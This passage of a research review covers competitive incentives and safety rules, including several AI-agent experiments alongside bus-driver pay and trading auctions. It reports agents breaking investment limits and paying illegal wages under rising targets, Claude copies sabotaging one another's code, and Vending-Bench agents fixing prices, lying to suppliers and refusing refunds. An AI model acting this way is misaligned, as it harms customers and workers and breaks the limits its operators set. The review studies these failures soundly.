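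In these larger races, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind. It chose Unsafe 19.7 per cent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33.1 per cent when in last place. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano, which chose Unsafe 83.6 per cent of the time when leading or tied and 86.5 per cent when in last place.

### Do the models understand the race?

A model can output a valid action without calculating its payoff, so Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game. They asked it 41 questions about the race in several forms and scored 685 answers.

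| What the question required | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Scoring the end of a race | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the state of the race from its history | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could recall the rules but usually couldn't apply them over several rounds. Unsafe looks better in every round, and its disadvantage appears only when a player adds up the risk to the prize. A player that can read the payoff table but can't calculate an expected payoff can't reliably tell when racing stops being worthwhile.

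Helping the model with the arithmetic did not improve its play. When the instructions stated how each action would affect its points, progress and risk in the current round, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52.0 to 60.8 per cent, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Its average payoff fell slightly, from 42.8 points to 42.2.

Renaming the actions also affected play. Pham and colleagues replaced Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and presented the same rules through different stories. Play differed between a story and a plain description of the game in six comparisons when P stood for Safe, by up to 34 percentage points, but in none when Q did. A player guided only by payoffs would have ignored both the letters and the stories. The researchers are cautious about this result because they alternated the letters between repetitions instead of testing every combination under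 matched conditions. The model also failed the comprehension test for this version, updating the race correctly only 12.5 per cent of the time.

All of this makes it harder to say that a language model "responds to incentives". Gemini 3 Flash almost halved its Unsafe play as the maximum risk rose from 10 to 90 per cent. It may have weighed the prize against the danger, or it may be more cautious whenever its instructions mention a 90 per cent risk. To tell these apart, researchers could raise the payoff for Unsafe until it was the better choice despite the high stated risk. Only a model that followed the payoffs would then go back to racing. A second test, changing only the prize, would bear most directly on the third premise.

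The audit covered only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven in the main comparison. Claude Opus 5 and the others may be able to do the calculations it failed, but Pham and colleagues did not check. The people in the original experiment, by contrast, had to pass a comprehension test before playing.

### Instructions can outweigh the odds

Pham and colleagues also added one of six descriptions of the company's executive to the models' instructions, ranging from very risk-averse to very willing to take risks. They tested this on five of the seven models and on two others, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4-nano the increase was 98.2 points, while raising the actual risk from 10 to 90 per cent had changed its Unsafe play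 by only 1 point.

A rule that changed the prize might therefore have little direct effect on an agent whose owner had told it to be bold. But an owner who no longer gained from winning would have less reason to give that instruction.

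## Language-model agents in markets and shared workspaces

In the race game, language models chose between two labelled actions. An agent that sells goods or writes code has many more options, and nobody labels the harmful ones. Researchers have tested such agents in simulated markets, on simulated social media and in a shared software project. The harm they counted was mostly dishonesty, rule-breaking or sabotage, so the experiments can't show how many accidents come from chosen risks. The experiments do help show whether harmful behaviour benefits the agents, whether agents give it up when it doesn't, and what can go wrong when agents stop competing.

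### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for candidates or social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

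El and Zou compared two ways of learning from those choices. In the simpler one, the model trained on the version most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. In the other, it also learned to predict the audience's comments on both versions. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the models' messages about new products, candidates and stories for harmful content.

The table shows how far each trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50 per cent, and what share of its messages contained misrepresentation or disinformation.

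| Model and task | Gain: choices only | Gain: choices and comments | False claims before training | After: choices only | After: choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 6.3 | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 5.4 | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
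| Llama, social media | 2.8 | 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in ten of the twelve comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in campaign messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts also increased for both models under both methods. Compared with the simpler method, training on comments brought slightly larger gains on average but had no consistent effect on harm. It led to more disinformation in Qwen's posts and less in Llama's.

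Most of these increases are small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57 per cent, but only from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent of pitches. The paper's headline figures also need some care because they pair results from different training methods or models. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales and the 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods. The Llama model with the 6.3-point gain misrepresented products only 5.7 per cent more often than before. For elections, the headline gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen.

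The results partly support the first premise. Winning and dishonesty usually increased together, and people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. But Qwen misrepresented products more often while winning almost no extra sales, and Llama's posts became more popular as their disinformation fell. Some false claims may have been a by-product of a more confident style rather than the reason a message won. El and Zou varied how the models learned from the audience, but not what winning was worth. Training the same models on versions picked at random would help separate the effect of competition from that of extra training.

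An experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues attribute to Ying and others gives clearer evidence that deception can benefit agents. The agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after each attempt. They came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

El and Zou's models were no longer learning from the audience's choices when they wrote about new products, but they kept the habits they had learned. The third premise therefore depends on retraining, as it does for the agents trained under contracts.

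### Harm that earned less than honesty

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) built a contest in which harmful behaviour was already a losing choice. Ten language models acted as investors in memes. In each round, they read a news article and an online discussion about a real event, then chose a meme and a community to post it in. They competed for karma, a score based on the votes that posts receive on Reddit. Harmful memes contained slurs, mocked people for traits such as disability or religion, presented invented claims as fact, or called for violence.

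The instructions did not identify the harmful memes, but they warned that edgy or offensive ones had a 30 per cent chance of removal and that removal carried a penalty. A meme with a popularity score of *b*, posted in the right community, earned 6*b* if it stayed up. A harmful meme lost 4*b* if moderators removed it. Its average earnings were therefore

0.7 × 6*b* − 0.3 × 4*b* = 3*b*,

which is half what an equally popular harmless meme would earn.

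Harmful memes were slightly more popular. With no moderation, the best harmful option would have earned about 5 per cent more on average than the best funny, harmless one. With a 30 per cent chance of removal, it earned about half as much and was the worse choice in all 98 events tested. Moderation had already removed the reward for the harmful choice, which is what a rule against racing is supposed to do.

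In the tournament, all ten agents played at once and could see one another's scores. If several chose the same community, each of them earned 30 per cent less.

| Final rank | Model | Harmful choices | Final karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 21.7% | 74,309 |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 21.7% | 71,752 |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.3% | 68,781 |
| 4 | Mistral Large | 50.0% | 54,465 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 29.2% | 53,231 |
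| 6 | Mistral Small 4 | 29.2% | 52,913 |
| 7 | Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 51,886 |
| 8 | Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 50,827 |
| 9 | Gemma3-12B | 87.5% | 39,939 |
| 10 | Gemma3-27B | 91.7% | 32,465 |

The stronger models may also have been better at choosing communities, so the ranking alone doesn't prove that restraint earned them more karma. Sakib and colleagues therefore replaced the result of each harmful choice with the same agent's average result for funny, harmless memes. With this substitution, nine of the ten agents would have finished with more karma.

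These agents already earned less from harmful memes, so a rule removing any gain from posting them would have given the agents no new reason to stop. A larger penalty didn't help either. Sakib and colleagues raised the stated chance of removal to 50 per cent, which cut a harmful meme's average earnings from 3*b* to *b*. The share of harmful choices rose from 30.3 to 36.4 per cent under neutral instructions and from 40.4 to 42.6 per cent under pressure. Both increases could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the expected fall.

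Sakib and colleagues think that the agents overestimated the reward for edgy content. If so, correcting that expectation might work better than adding another penalty. However, the small model in the race audit did not play more safely when its instructions explained the effects of each move.

The paper's most striking figure on punishment is weaker evidence. Agents chose a harmful meme 63.3 per cent of the time after a removal and 34.5 per cent of the time after a round with no removal. But moderators mostly removed harmful memes, so the agents that had just lost a post were largely those that chose harmful memes most often. The gap would appear even if punishment had no effect. The agents also weren't completely indifferent to risk. Four models under pressure made harmful choices 8 to 17 percentage points more often when the stated chance of removal fell from 30 to 20 per cent.

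### Elimination and impossible targets

Outside the tournament, Sakib and colleagues tested what made agents choose harm more often by changing one part of the instructions at a time, across three models and 33 events. Neither telling the agents to pursue karma aggressively nor doubling their target made much difference. But adding a rule that agents would be eliminated for failing, even in calm language, raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 per cent. The uncertainty range for this increase is 1 to 17 percentage points, so its size is unclear.

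This suggests that what happens to the losers may matter as much as the winner's prize. A firm that expects to close if it falls behind could still take risks even after a rule halved the reward for coming first. However, when the models were under the same pressure but had no stake of their own and were advising a client, they recommended harmful memes 9 percentage points more often than they had chosen them before.

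*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested agents that had performance targets but no rivals. Their jobs included managing investments, setting wages and selling through an online platform. Harm meant breaking a legal or institutional limit, deceiving people, discriminating or misusing private data. The test covered 828 cases and eight models. Even when nobody asked the agents to break a rule, 10.1 to 29.5 per cent of their actions broke one, depending on the model.

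Agents sometimes broke a rule less often when explicitly asked to break it than when given only a target. In one set of cases, investment agents had to keep each holding below a limit. None of the eight models broke the limit when a user asked them to, but two broke it more than 90 per cent of the time when they had only a target for returns.

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods, raising the target every ten periods for one group and keeping it fixed for a matched group. All the investment agents obeyed the limit in the first ten periods. Once the rising target was higher than any permitted trade could reach, the agents given that target broke the limit in 87.5 per cent of decisions on average. Agents with a fixed target never broke the limit.

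In the wage-setting job, the target eventually fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five of the eight models then paid illegal wages at least some of the time, while the other three kept to the minimum and missed the target. Agents with a fixed target again broke no rules. In online selling, however, the rising target caused no extra violations.

This is better evidence for the third premise than the meme contest, because the same models did the same jobs with and without the pressure. The agents' behaviour changed with the target in two of the three jobs. But the result counts against the first premise, since these agents broke rules without a competitor, as a lone developer sometimes does in the race model. Ending rivalry could help if rivalry leads owners to set impossible targets, but not if they would set them anyway.

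### A payment rule that selects agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) changed the payment rule itself. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with slightly different instructions, answered one arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with an altered copy of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents therefore competed to survive and be copied, and a wrong answer counted as the harm.

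One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other charged them 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote and nothing for mistakes. At the start, agents wrote about 310 tokens per question and got 37 per cent of answers right. In the market that charged for tokens, a typical agent therefore lost about 210 units a round and would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

| Market | Correct at the start | Correct at the end | Tokens at the start | Tokens at the end |
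|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

These are averages over ten runs of each market. In the version without payments, random rewriting alone may have pushed the agents towards longer and more accurate answers, though that change was not statistically significant. Final accuracy in both markets with payments differed significantly from this baseline.

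No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds. The rule changed behaviour only by determining which agents survived, as imitation does in the race models. A company that shuts down its unprofitable agents and copies the profitable ones could produce the same effect. The third premise can therefore hold for a population of agents even if no single agent reacts to a change in its reward.

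The collapse in accuracy also shows how the fifth premise can fail. Working through a calculation uses tokens, so the charge favoured agents that skipped the working. Charging for one behaviour can worsen a linked behaviour that isn't charged for. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that charge for both.

These agents never traded or communicated, and all ran on the same model. The two markets also differed in what they fined and what they charged for, so the experiment compares two whole payment rules and doesn't isolate the effect of reducing a single reward.

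### Conflicting instructions on one project

Agents can also compete when nobody has offered a prize. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) examines agents that share codebases, markets and other social systems. A passage quoted by skybrian in *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems* describes an experiment based on behaviour that Anthropic had already seen in real use. Researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one Python program and watched them for four hours. Each had to convert the program to a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first.

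The agents were competing for control of the project, since the software could not be written entirely in each of three languages. The study found that such situations could quickly lead to sabotage and escalation, according to *When AI Agents Clash*, an article on the technology site Techstrong.ai.

In this conflict, each agent had an instruction that it could carry out only if the others failed. None had a reward for finishing first, so removing such a reward would not settle the conflict. Someone with authority over all three would have to choose a language. OpenAI's chain of command does not resolve a conflict between equally ranked users who have each instructed a different agent.

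Some of the conflict may also have arisen because the agents did not know about each other at the start. An agent that found its work undone could have mistaken another agent's edits for a fault and repeated the work. Rerunning the experiment with agents that are told about each other beforehand would show how much of the conflict came from this, and giving all three the same target language would show how much came from their instructions.

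### When agents stop competing on price

In a market, agents that stop competing can harm customers by fixing prices. Vending-Bench, a test created by the AI safety company Andon Labs, has produced several examples. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and dealing with disruptions. In a competitive version called Arena, several agents each run a machine at the same location and compete for customers and profit. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there to fix prices. Other harms include lying to suppliers and refusing refunds.

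A test in July 2026 put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in the same market. The agents bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch report recounted by Reece (2026). Sol then cut its own price to $2.14. Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182 (Vending Times, 2026).

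An example with invented sales figures shows why such pacts are hard to keep, and why a rule against competing would strengthen them. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day from whichever machine is cheapest. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a profit of $65. If one cuts its price to $2.14, it sells all 300 and makes $192. Its rivals then have a reason to cut their prices too, and customers benefit.

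Suppose a rule divided customers equally among the agents whatever their prices, just as an equal split divides the prize in a race. An agent that cut its price to $2.14 would then reduce its profit from $65 to $64. An agent that raised its price to $3 would increase its profit to $150, if customers kept buying. The kind of rule that made Safe the best choice in the nine-round game would therefore remove any reason to keep prices low.

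The agents need little encouragement to collude. In *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post about eight-round auctions, all the models tested used a message channel to agree on prices and enforce the agreements, though their instructions did not suggest it. Agents may not need to talk to each other to collude. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Tian in which two agents coordinated their prices using strategic advice written by an optimising program.

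Yet models facing the same incentives have behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models but also performed worse. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one of the three to propose price-fixing. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other Andon Labs business simulations. Whether an agent colludes therefore depends on its training as well as the money at stake.

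Honest agents don't always earn less. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relayed Sam Altman's claim, citing Andon Labs' results, that GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman runs the company that makes GPT-5.5, so he had an interest in the comparison.

These tests show that language-model agents readily form cartels when market conditions allow it, but not that a safety rule causes collusion. The agents fixed prices while they could still profit from undercutting each other, and nobody had tried to stop them racing. To test the fifth premise directly, researchers would have to compare prices in runs with and without a safety rule.

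### Forbidding dangerous acts but not competition

A safety rule can forbid particular dangerous acts and still let agents compete on price. In the vending market, agents could go on undercutting each other under a rule that required genuine refunds and banned invented quotes from rival suppliers. TechRepublic reported problems with Opus 5 on both refunds and quotes. Similarly, two robotaxi companies could still compete on fares if a regulator banned their cars from forcing their way into gaps.

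It also matters who sets the rule. If competitors negotiate it, they can also discuss prices. A regulator can set it without giving them that opportunity, and can limit any messages between agents to what safety requires, such as a car's position and planned route. A separate ban on price-fixing would still be necessary, and somebody would have to enforce it. TechRepublic reported that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later moved towards similar coordination.

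A narrow rule also leaves the reward for winning in place, so agents still have a reason to look for harmful acts the rule doesn't cover, as Sony's racing agent did. This is less of a problem when a clear numerical limit separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Ling and colleagues' agents broke investment limits and paid illegal wages, but ordinary software could have rejected those trades and wages before they took effect, whatever the agents' targets were.

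Deception is harder to block, because a checker has to judge what a statement leaves out or plays down. Ling and colleagues used a language model to judge such cases and compared a sample of its decisions with human judgments. The model and the people agreed in 89 per cent of cases overall, but in only 77 per cent of cases where a statement played down a problem, because the model tended to miss those violations.

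Sakib and colleagues trained a small model to block harmful memes before agents could post them. It made the right decision 97.5 per cent of the time, but its input included the label that determined the right answer, so this figure is weak evidence of how well it would work in practice. On two outside collections of memes, its accuracy was 78 and 58 per cent. That was better than the larger models they tried, but an agent with a strong reason to post harmful memes could still get many of them through.

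## Field tests: bus drivers' pay and trading by auction

Outside the laboratory, bus companies and stock exchanges have also changed what competitors gain by arriving first. These changes test the third premise, that behaviour changes when the gain is removed, and the fifth, that the risk does not return in another form. Researchers have counted real collisions involving buses, but the drivers are people. They have also studied trading, where the competitors are programs, but there they have mostly measured financial effects.

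### Why Santiago's buses raced

Until 2007, most bus drivers in Santiago, Chile, earned a share of every fare they collected, while drivers at two companies earned a fixed wage. Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz (2005), in *The War for the Fare*, compared the two groups. The fare was about 50 US cents, and drivers paid by the fare kept 5 to 10 cents of it.

People at a stop usually board the first bus that will take them. A driver who overtakes the bus in front collects the passengers waiting at the next few stops, leaving almost none for the driver behind. If 12 people are waiting, overtaking earns the driver between 60 cents and $1.20. Nearly all of that comes from the other driver's earnings, since the passengers would have travelled anyway. In a survey by Johnson and colleagues, 63 per cent of drivers paid per passenger said they always tried to pass the bus in front when two were travelling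 together.

Drivers also bought information about their rivals from people known as *sapos*, or frogs, who stood at bus stops and noted when each bus arrived. A driver who heard that the last bus had left a minute ago could try to overtake it, or hang back while more passengers gathered.

### Accidents under the two kinds of pay

The accident figures come from Chilean police data for about six months of 2004. The last row of the table is the difference between the two rows above it.

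| Accidents per million kilometres | Paid per passenger | Fixed wage |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 10.03 | 5.98 |
| Caused by the bus | 5.02 | 2.88 |
| Not caused by the bus | 5.01 | 3.10 |

Buses whose drivers were paid per passenger had about 67 per cent more accidents per kilometre than buses whose drivers earned a fixed wage. For accidents that the bus caused, the difference was 74 per cent. This second figure is imprecise because the fixed-wage buses covered only about 3 per cent of the distance and caused 39 accidents, against 1,941 for the others. Allowing only for chance, the true difference could be between roughly 27 and 140 per cent.

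The last row casts doubt on the claim that pay explains the gap, because accidents that the bus did not cause were also 62 per cent more common among drivers paid per passenger. If busier or more dangerous streets explain that difference, they probably also led to more accidents that buses caused. After adjusting for this, pay would account for only about 8 per cent more accidents. That is probably too low, because a bus that brakes hard or cuts across a lane can also cause collisions for which the police blame somebody else. From the published comparison, we can't tell where the true effect lies between 8 per cent and the full gap.

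The two groups differed in more than pay. According to *How do driver compensation schemes affect bus system performance?*, an earlier paper on the same comparison, the fixed-wage companies held new concessions for routes that fed metro stations. The other buses, about 8,000, belonged to as many as 3,000 owners, who may have maintained them less well or supervised their drivers less closely. Drivers who enjoyed taking risks may also have preferred to work for a share of the fares. But the journalist Felix Salmon notes in *Report Report Report 1* that companies paying per passenger were less likely to report minor accidents, so the real gap may have been wider.

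### The price of calmer driving

The fixed wage made buses less regular. A driver with no interest in the number of passengers has little reason to keep away from the bus in front, so buses bunch together. Bunching lengthens the average wait even if the number of buses stays the same. For passengers who turn up at random,

average wait = m/2 + v/2m,

where m is the average gap between buses and v is the variance of the gaps. Buses exactly 10 minutes apart give an average wait of 5 minutes. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 18 minutes, the average gap is still 10, but nine passengers in ten arrive during a long one and the average wait rises to 8.2 minutes.

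Johnson and colleagues timed buses on 32 routes and found that passengers waited about 10 per cent longer where drivers earned a fixed wage. *The War for the Fare* (2015), the version published ten years later, estimates that paying drivers per passenger cut waiting times by 13 per cent. The fifth premise therefore fails to a limited extent, because fixed wages replaced some of the harm from racing with longer waits.

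In an email that Salmon published, Reiley valued the extra waiting time at $38,000 a day, or about $14 million a year. The study estimated that Santiago would avoid 55 deaths and about 1,730 injuries a year if every bus had the accident rate of the fixed-wage buses. Ignoring the injuries, the extra waiting would cost about $250,000 for each life saved, or about $1 million if pay explained only a quarter of the accident gap. The case for the fixed wage therefore holds despite considerable doubt about the accident figures, though not under the lowest estimate above.

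Pay per passenger had other drawbacks. Salmon quotes the study's finding that drivers sometimes drove past a person waiting alone at a stop, because the time spent picking them up was worth more than the fare. Drivers also accelerated hard as soon as people had boarded.

Reiley wanted to keep the short waits but end the racing. The study suggests using GPS to show drivers where the other buses are and paying a bonus for even spacing. Drivers would then gain by keeping their distance from the bus in front, whereas pay per passenger often rewarded them for passing it. Salmon objected that drivers might skip stops to protect their spacing, or become less willing to help passengers in wheelchairs.

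### After the whole city changed

An owner who disliked the racing could not sensibly end it alone. Johnson and colleagues point out that if one owner's driver had switched to a fixed wage, drivers still paid per passenger would have taken that bus's passengers. The owner faced the same problem as the buyer of an altruistic car, and only a rule that applied to everyone could remove it.

That rule came with Transantiago, the February 2007 reform that replaced the small owners with 14 bus operators. The plan was to pay all drivers a fixed wage, partly because of this research. Muñoz and Gschwender (2008) found that accidents fell substantially after the reform, according to seminar slides on *Team-based incentives in transportation firms* (Ramírez, Galilea and colleagues, 2022). Attacks on drivers also fell, and drivers stopped discriminating against students.

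But the reform changed much more than pay. Muñoz, Batarce and Hidalgo (2013) report in *Transantiago, five years after its launch* that buses covered 481 million kilometres in service in 2008. The 2004 figures that Johnson and colleagues used add up to about 800 million a year. If the two totals are comparable, accidents would have fallen by about 40 per cent even if the rate per kilometre had not changed. Many passengers had also moved to the metro, where trips rose from 331 million in 2006 to 601 million in 2007, and the operators were replacing old buses. A fall in accidents after 2007 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of wages.

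Bogotá had a similar problem, known as the *guerra del centavo*, or penny war. The World Bank credits one reform there with reducing accidents, and describes a later one that was meant to end the penny war. As in Santiago, the city reorganised its buses at the same time, so pay may not have been the main cause of the fall in accidents.

Fixed pay also gives drivers no reason to make sure that passengers pay. Muñoz and colleagues report that fare evasion on Santiago's buses rose above 20 per cent. They list several causes besides drivers' pay, including a 50 per cent rise in fares over three years, crowded buses that people entered by the back door, and the low chance of a fine. Evasion was 38.3 per cent in the first half of 2024, according to the slides on the later experiment.

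### Paying drivers as a team

Ramírez and colleagues tested a way of sharing the reward among drivers while keeping some of their incentive to work. In their experiment, 157 people familiar with the transport business drove a simulated bus along a route with ten stops, choosing a speed between 20 and 40 kilometres an hour and how much effort to put into checking fares. One group earned a fixed amount per period, another earned 35 units for each passenger on their own bus, and a third earned 15 units for each passenger carried by their team of three buses.

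| Pay | Average speed | Standard deviation of speed | Paying passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 27.6 km/h | 0.69 km/h | 182 |
| Individual | 28.3 km/h | 4.9 km/h | 190 |
| Team | 27.8 km/h | 3.7 km/h | 191 |

Individual pay barely changed drivers' average speed but made their speed much more erratic. Drivers slowed down to collect more passengers where many were waiting, which left fewer for the bus behind, and sped up where few were waiting. Team pay removed the benefit of taking passengers from a teammate and attracted just as many paying passengers as individual pay did. Participants on a fixed wage made no effort to check fares. Some people on team pay left the checking to others, as the objection to shared rewards predicts, but enough people did check to make up for it.

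The experiment recorded no accidents. The two neighbouring buses were simulated and always drove at 27.5 kilometres an hour, whereas on the streets of Santiago the other drivers could respond. This difference may explain why individual pay made the gaps between buses less even in the experiment but more even in Santiago.

Restoring some of the reward for carrying passengers does not necessarily make drivers race again. *Application of an incentive for bus drivers to achieve an improvement* (2020) describes a Transantiago operator that paid drivers a bonus for carrying more passengers. Drivers on long routes carried 9 per cent more, while speed fell by about 3 per cent, perhaps because they stopped more often. A return to racing would have raised speeds, although the fall does not prove that the buses were safer.

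### From drivers to learned controllers

Bus drivers can get hurt in their own collisions, lose their licences and feel guilty about injuring someone. They also understand a new contract as soon as they read it, whereas a learned controller may need retraining.

A fixed wage would also work differently for a controller. A person on a fixed wage still drives the route to keep the job. But a controller that got the same reward whatever it did during reinforcement learning would not learn to drive, because training would have nothing to reinforce. Its designers would have to reward something else, such as even spacing, which could cause its own problems. The Santiago comparison therefore supports the idea that pay affects how aggressively people drive, but it is little help in estimating how large the effect would be for a machine.

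### Why trading rewards the fastest program

In most stock markets, an exchange's computer handles orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00 each. Then a related price changes on another exchange, and everybody who sees it now values the shares at £10.05. The offer is now out of date, or stale, so the firm tries to cancel it while other firms send orders to buy at the old price. If a buyer's order arrives first, that buyer makes £50 at the seller's expense, but if the cancellation arrives first, nobody gains.

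A trader can win the whole £50 by being only slightly faster than the others, and gains nothing more by being much faster. If nine buyers go after the offer and the seller is just as fast as they are, the seller's cancellation arrives first only about one time in ten. Sellers make up for these losses by asking slightly higher prices, which other investors pay.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that this reward is a product of the market's design. They studied an American share fund and a futures contract that both follow the S&P 500 index, so their prices should move together. When a gap opened between the prices, traders could profit from it. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Traders had spent heavily on speed, but each improvement only raised the speed that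 everyone needed.

### How a batch auction removes the advantage

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together in an auction. All trades in an auction take place at the one price where supply meets demand. Orders that arrive early in the period get no priority over later ones.

Suppose the fastest buyer's order reaches the exchange 100 millionths of a second after the news, and the seller's cancellation takes 110 millionths. In a continuous market, the buyer wins £50 every time. With an auction every tenth of a second, both messages usually arrive before the next auction, so the seller cancels in time. The buyer's lead matters only if the auction takes place in the 10 millionths of a second between the two messages, which happens one time in 10,000. The buyer's average gain falls from £50 to half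 a penny.

With 1,000 such price changes a day, the lead would be worth £50,000 a day in the continuous market and £5 with auctions. A firm would therefore have reason to pay £10,000 a day for a faster connection in the continuous market, but not with auctions.

The auction also protects a seller who is too slow to cancel. If several buyers get their orders in on time, none of them can win by being first, so they have to outbid each other. Since the shares are now worth £10.05, the bidding pushes the price to about that level and the seller loses almost nothing.

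Polborn's model suggests this remedy, since contests in the model are less dangerous when a small lead matters less. The way the exchange matches orders removes the gain from a small lead, so the exchange doesn't have to confiscate profits or inspect anyone's equipment. A trader who learns something important a full second before everyone else would still profit. If the same shares also trade on an exchange without auctions, the race can continue there, which is how the fifth premise could fail.

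### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market records show only the orders that succeeded, so a race looks like a single trade. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. The 2.2 billion messages cover FTSE 350 shares over 43 trading days in 2015, according to the NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

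Traders raced over the shares of each large company in the FTSE 100 about once a minute, or roughly 500 times in a trading day. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Aquilina and colleagues found that races made up about a fifth of all trading volume and that six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

The average race was worth only about half of the smallest step by which a share price can move. But the researchers estimate that together the races act like a tax of about 0.005 per cent on trading, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. They calculate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent. They estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide, though this figure applies results from London to exchanges they did not study.

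These figures strongly support the first premise. The firms in a race all see roughly the same public information, and a firm profits from speed because it gets ahead of the others. The 17 per cent is a forecast of a new design's effect, since the London exchange had not changed its rules.

### What happens when the market changes

*Experiments in High-Frequency Trading* (Aldrich and López Vargas, 2020) compared continuous trading with batch auctions in a laboratory market where traders could pay for a faster connection. It reports that under auctions, traders spent less on speed and took advantage of stale offers less often. Trading also cost less, and the gap between buying and selling prices was steadier. This supports the third premise more directly than the London data, because the experimenters changed the market's rules and watched how people responded.

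Taiwan's stock exchange made the opposite change in March 2020, when it replaced auctions held every few seconds with continuous trading. Share prices around the world were then falling sharply because of the pandemic, so a simple before-and-after comparison of trading costs or price swings would mix up the effects of the new design and the crisis.

None of the outcomes in the London study or the laboratory comparison counts as an accident. A fast trader who buys from a slow seller deliberately takes money from that seller. Firms also choose to spend money on faster connections, though the spending is wasted if it only changes who wins. A sudden price crash that no trader intended would count as an accident, and so would a faulty program that sent thousands of mistaken orders.

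Batch auctions might reduce such accidents. In a letter to the American futures regulator that accompanied their earlier paper, Budish and colleagues argued that auctions would make very brief crashes less likely, because more shares would be on offer near the current price. They added that continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast, while auctions allow for their limits. Auctions might also affect how carefully firms check their orders. In a race that lasts 10 millionths of a second, a safety check that takes 5 millionths could make a firm lose, but it would hardly matter with a tenth of a second between auctions. These arguments are reasonable, but neither the London data nor the laboratory experiment measured crashes or skipped checks.

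### When the race gets safer

A rule-maker may keep the prize the same and make accidents less harmful, for example by requiring stronger cars. Competitors may then take more risks because a mistake does them less harm, a response economists call risk compensation or the Peltzman effect. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) tested for this effect in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, and concluded that drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer.

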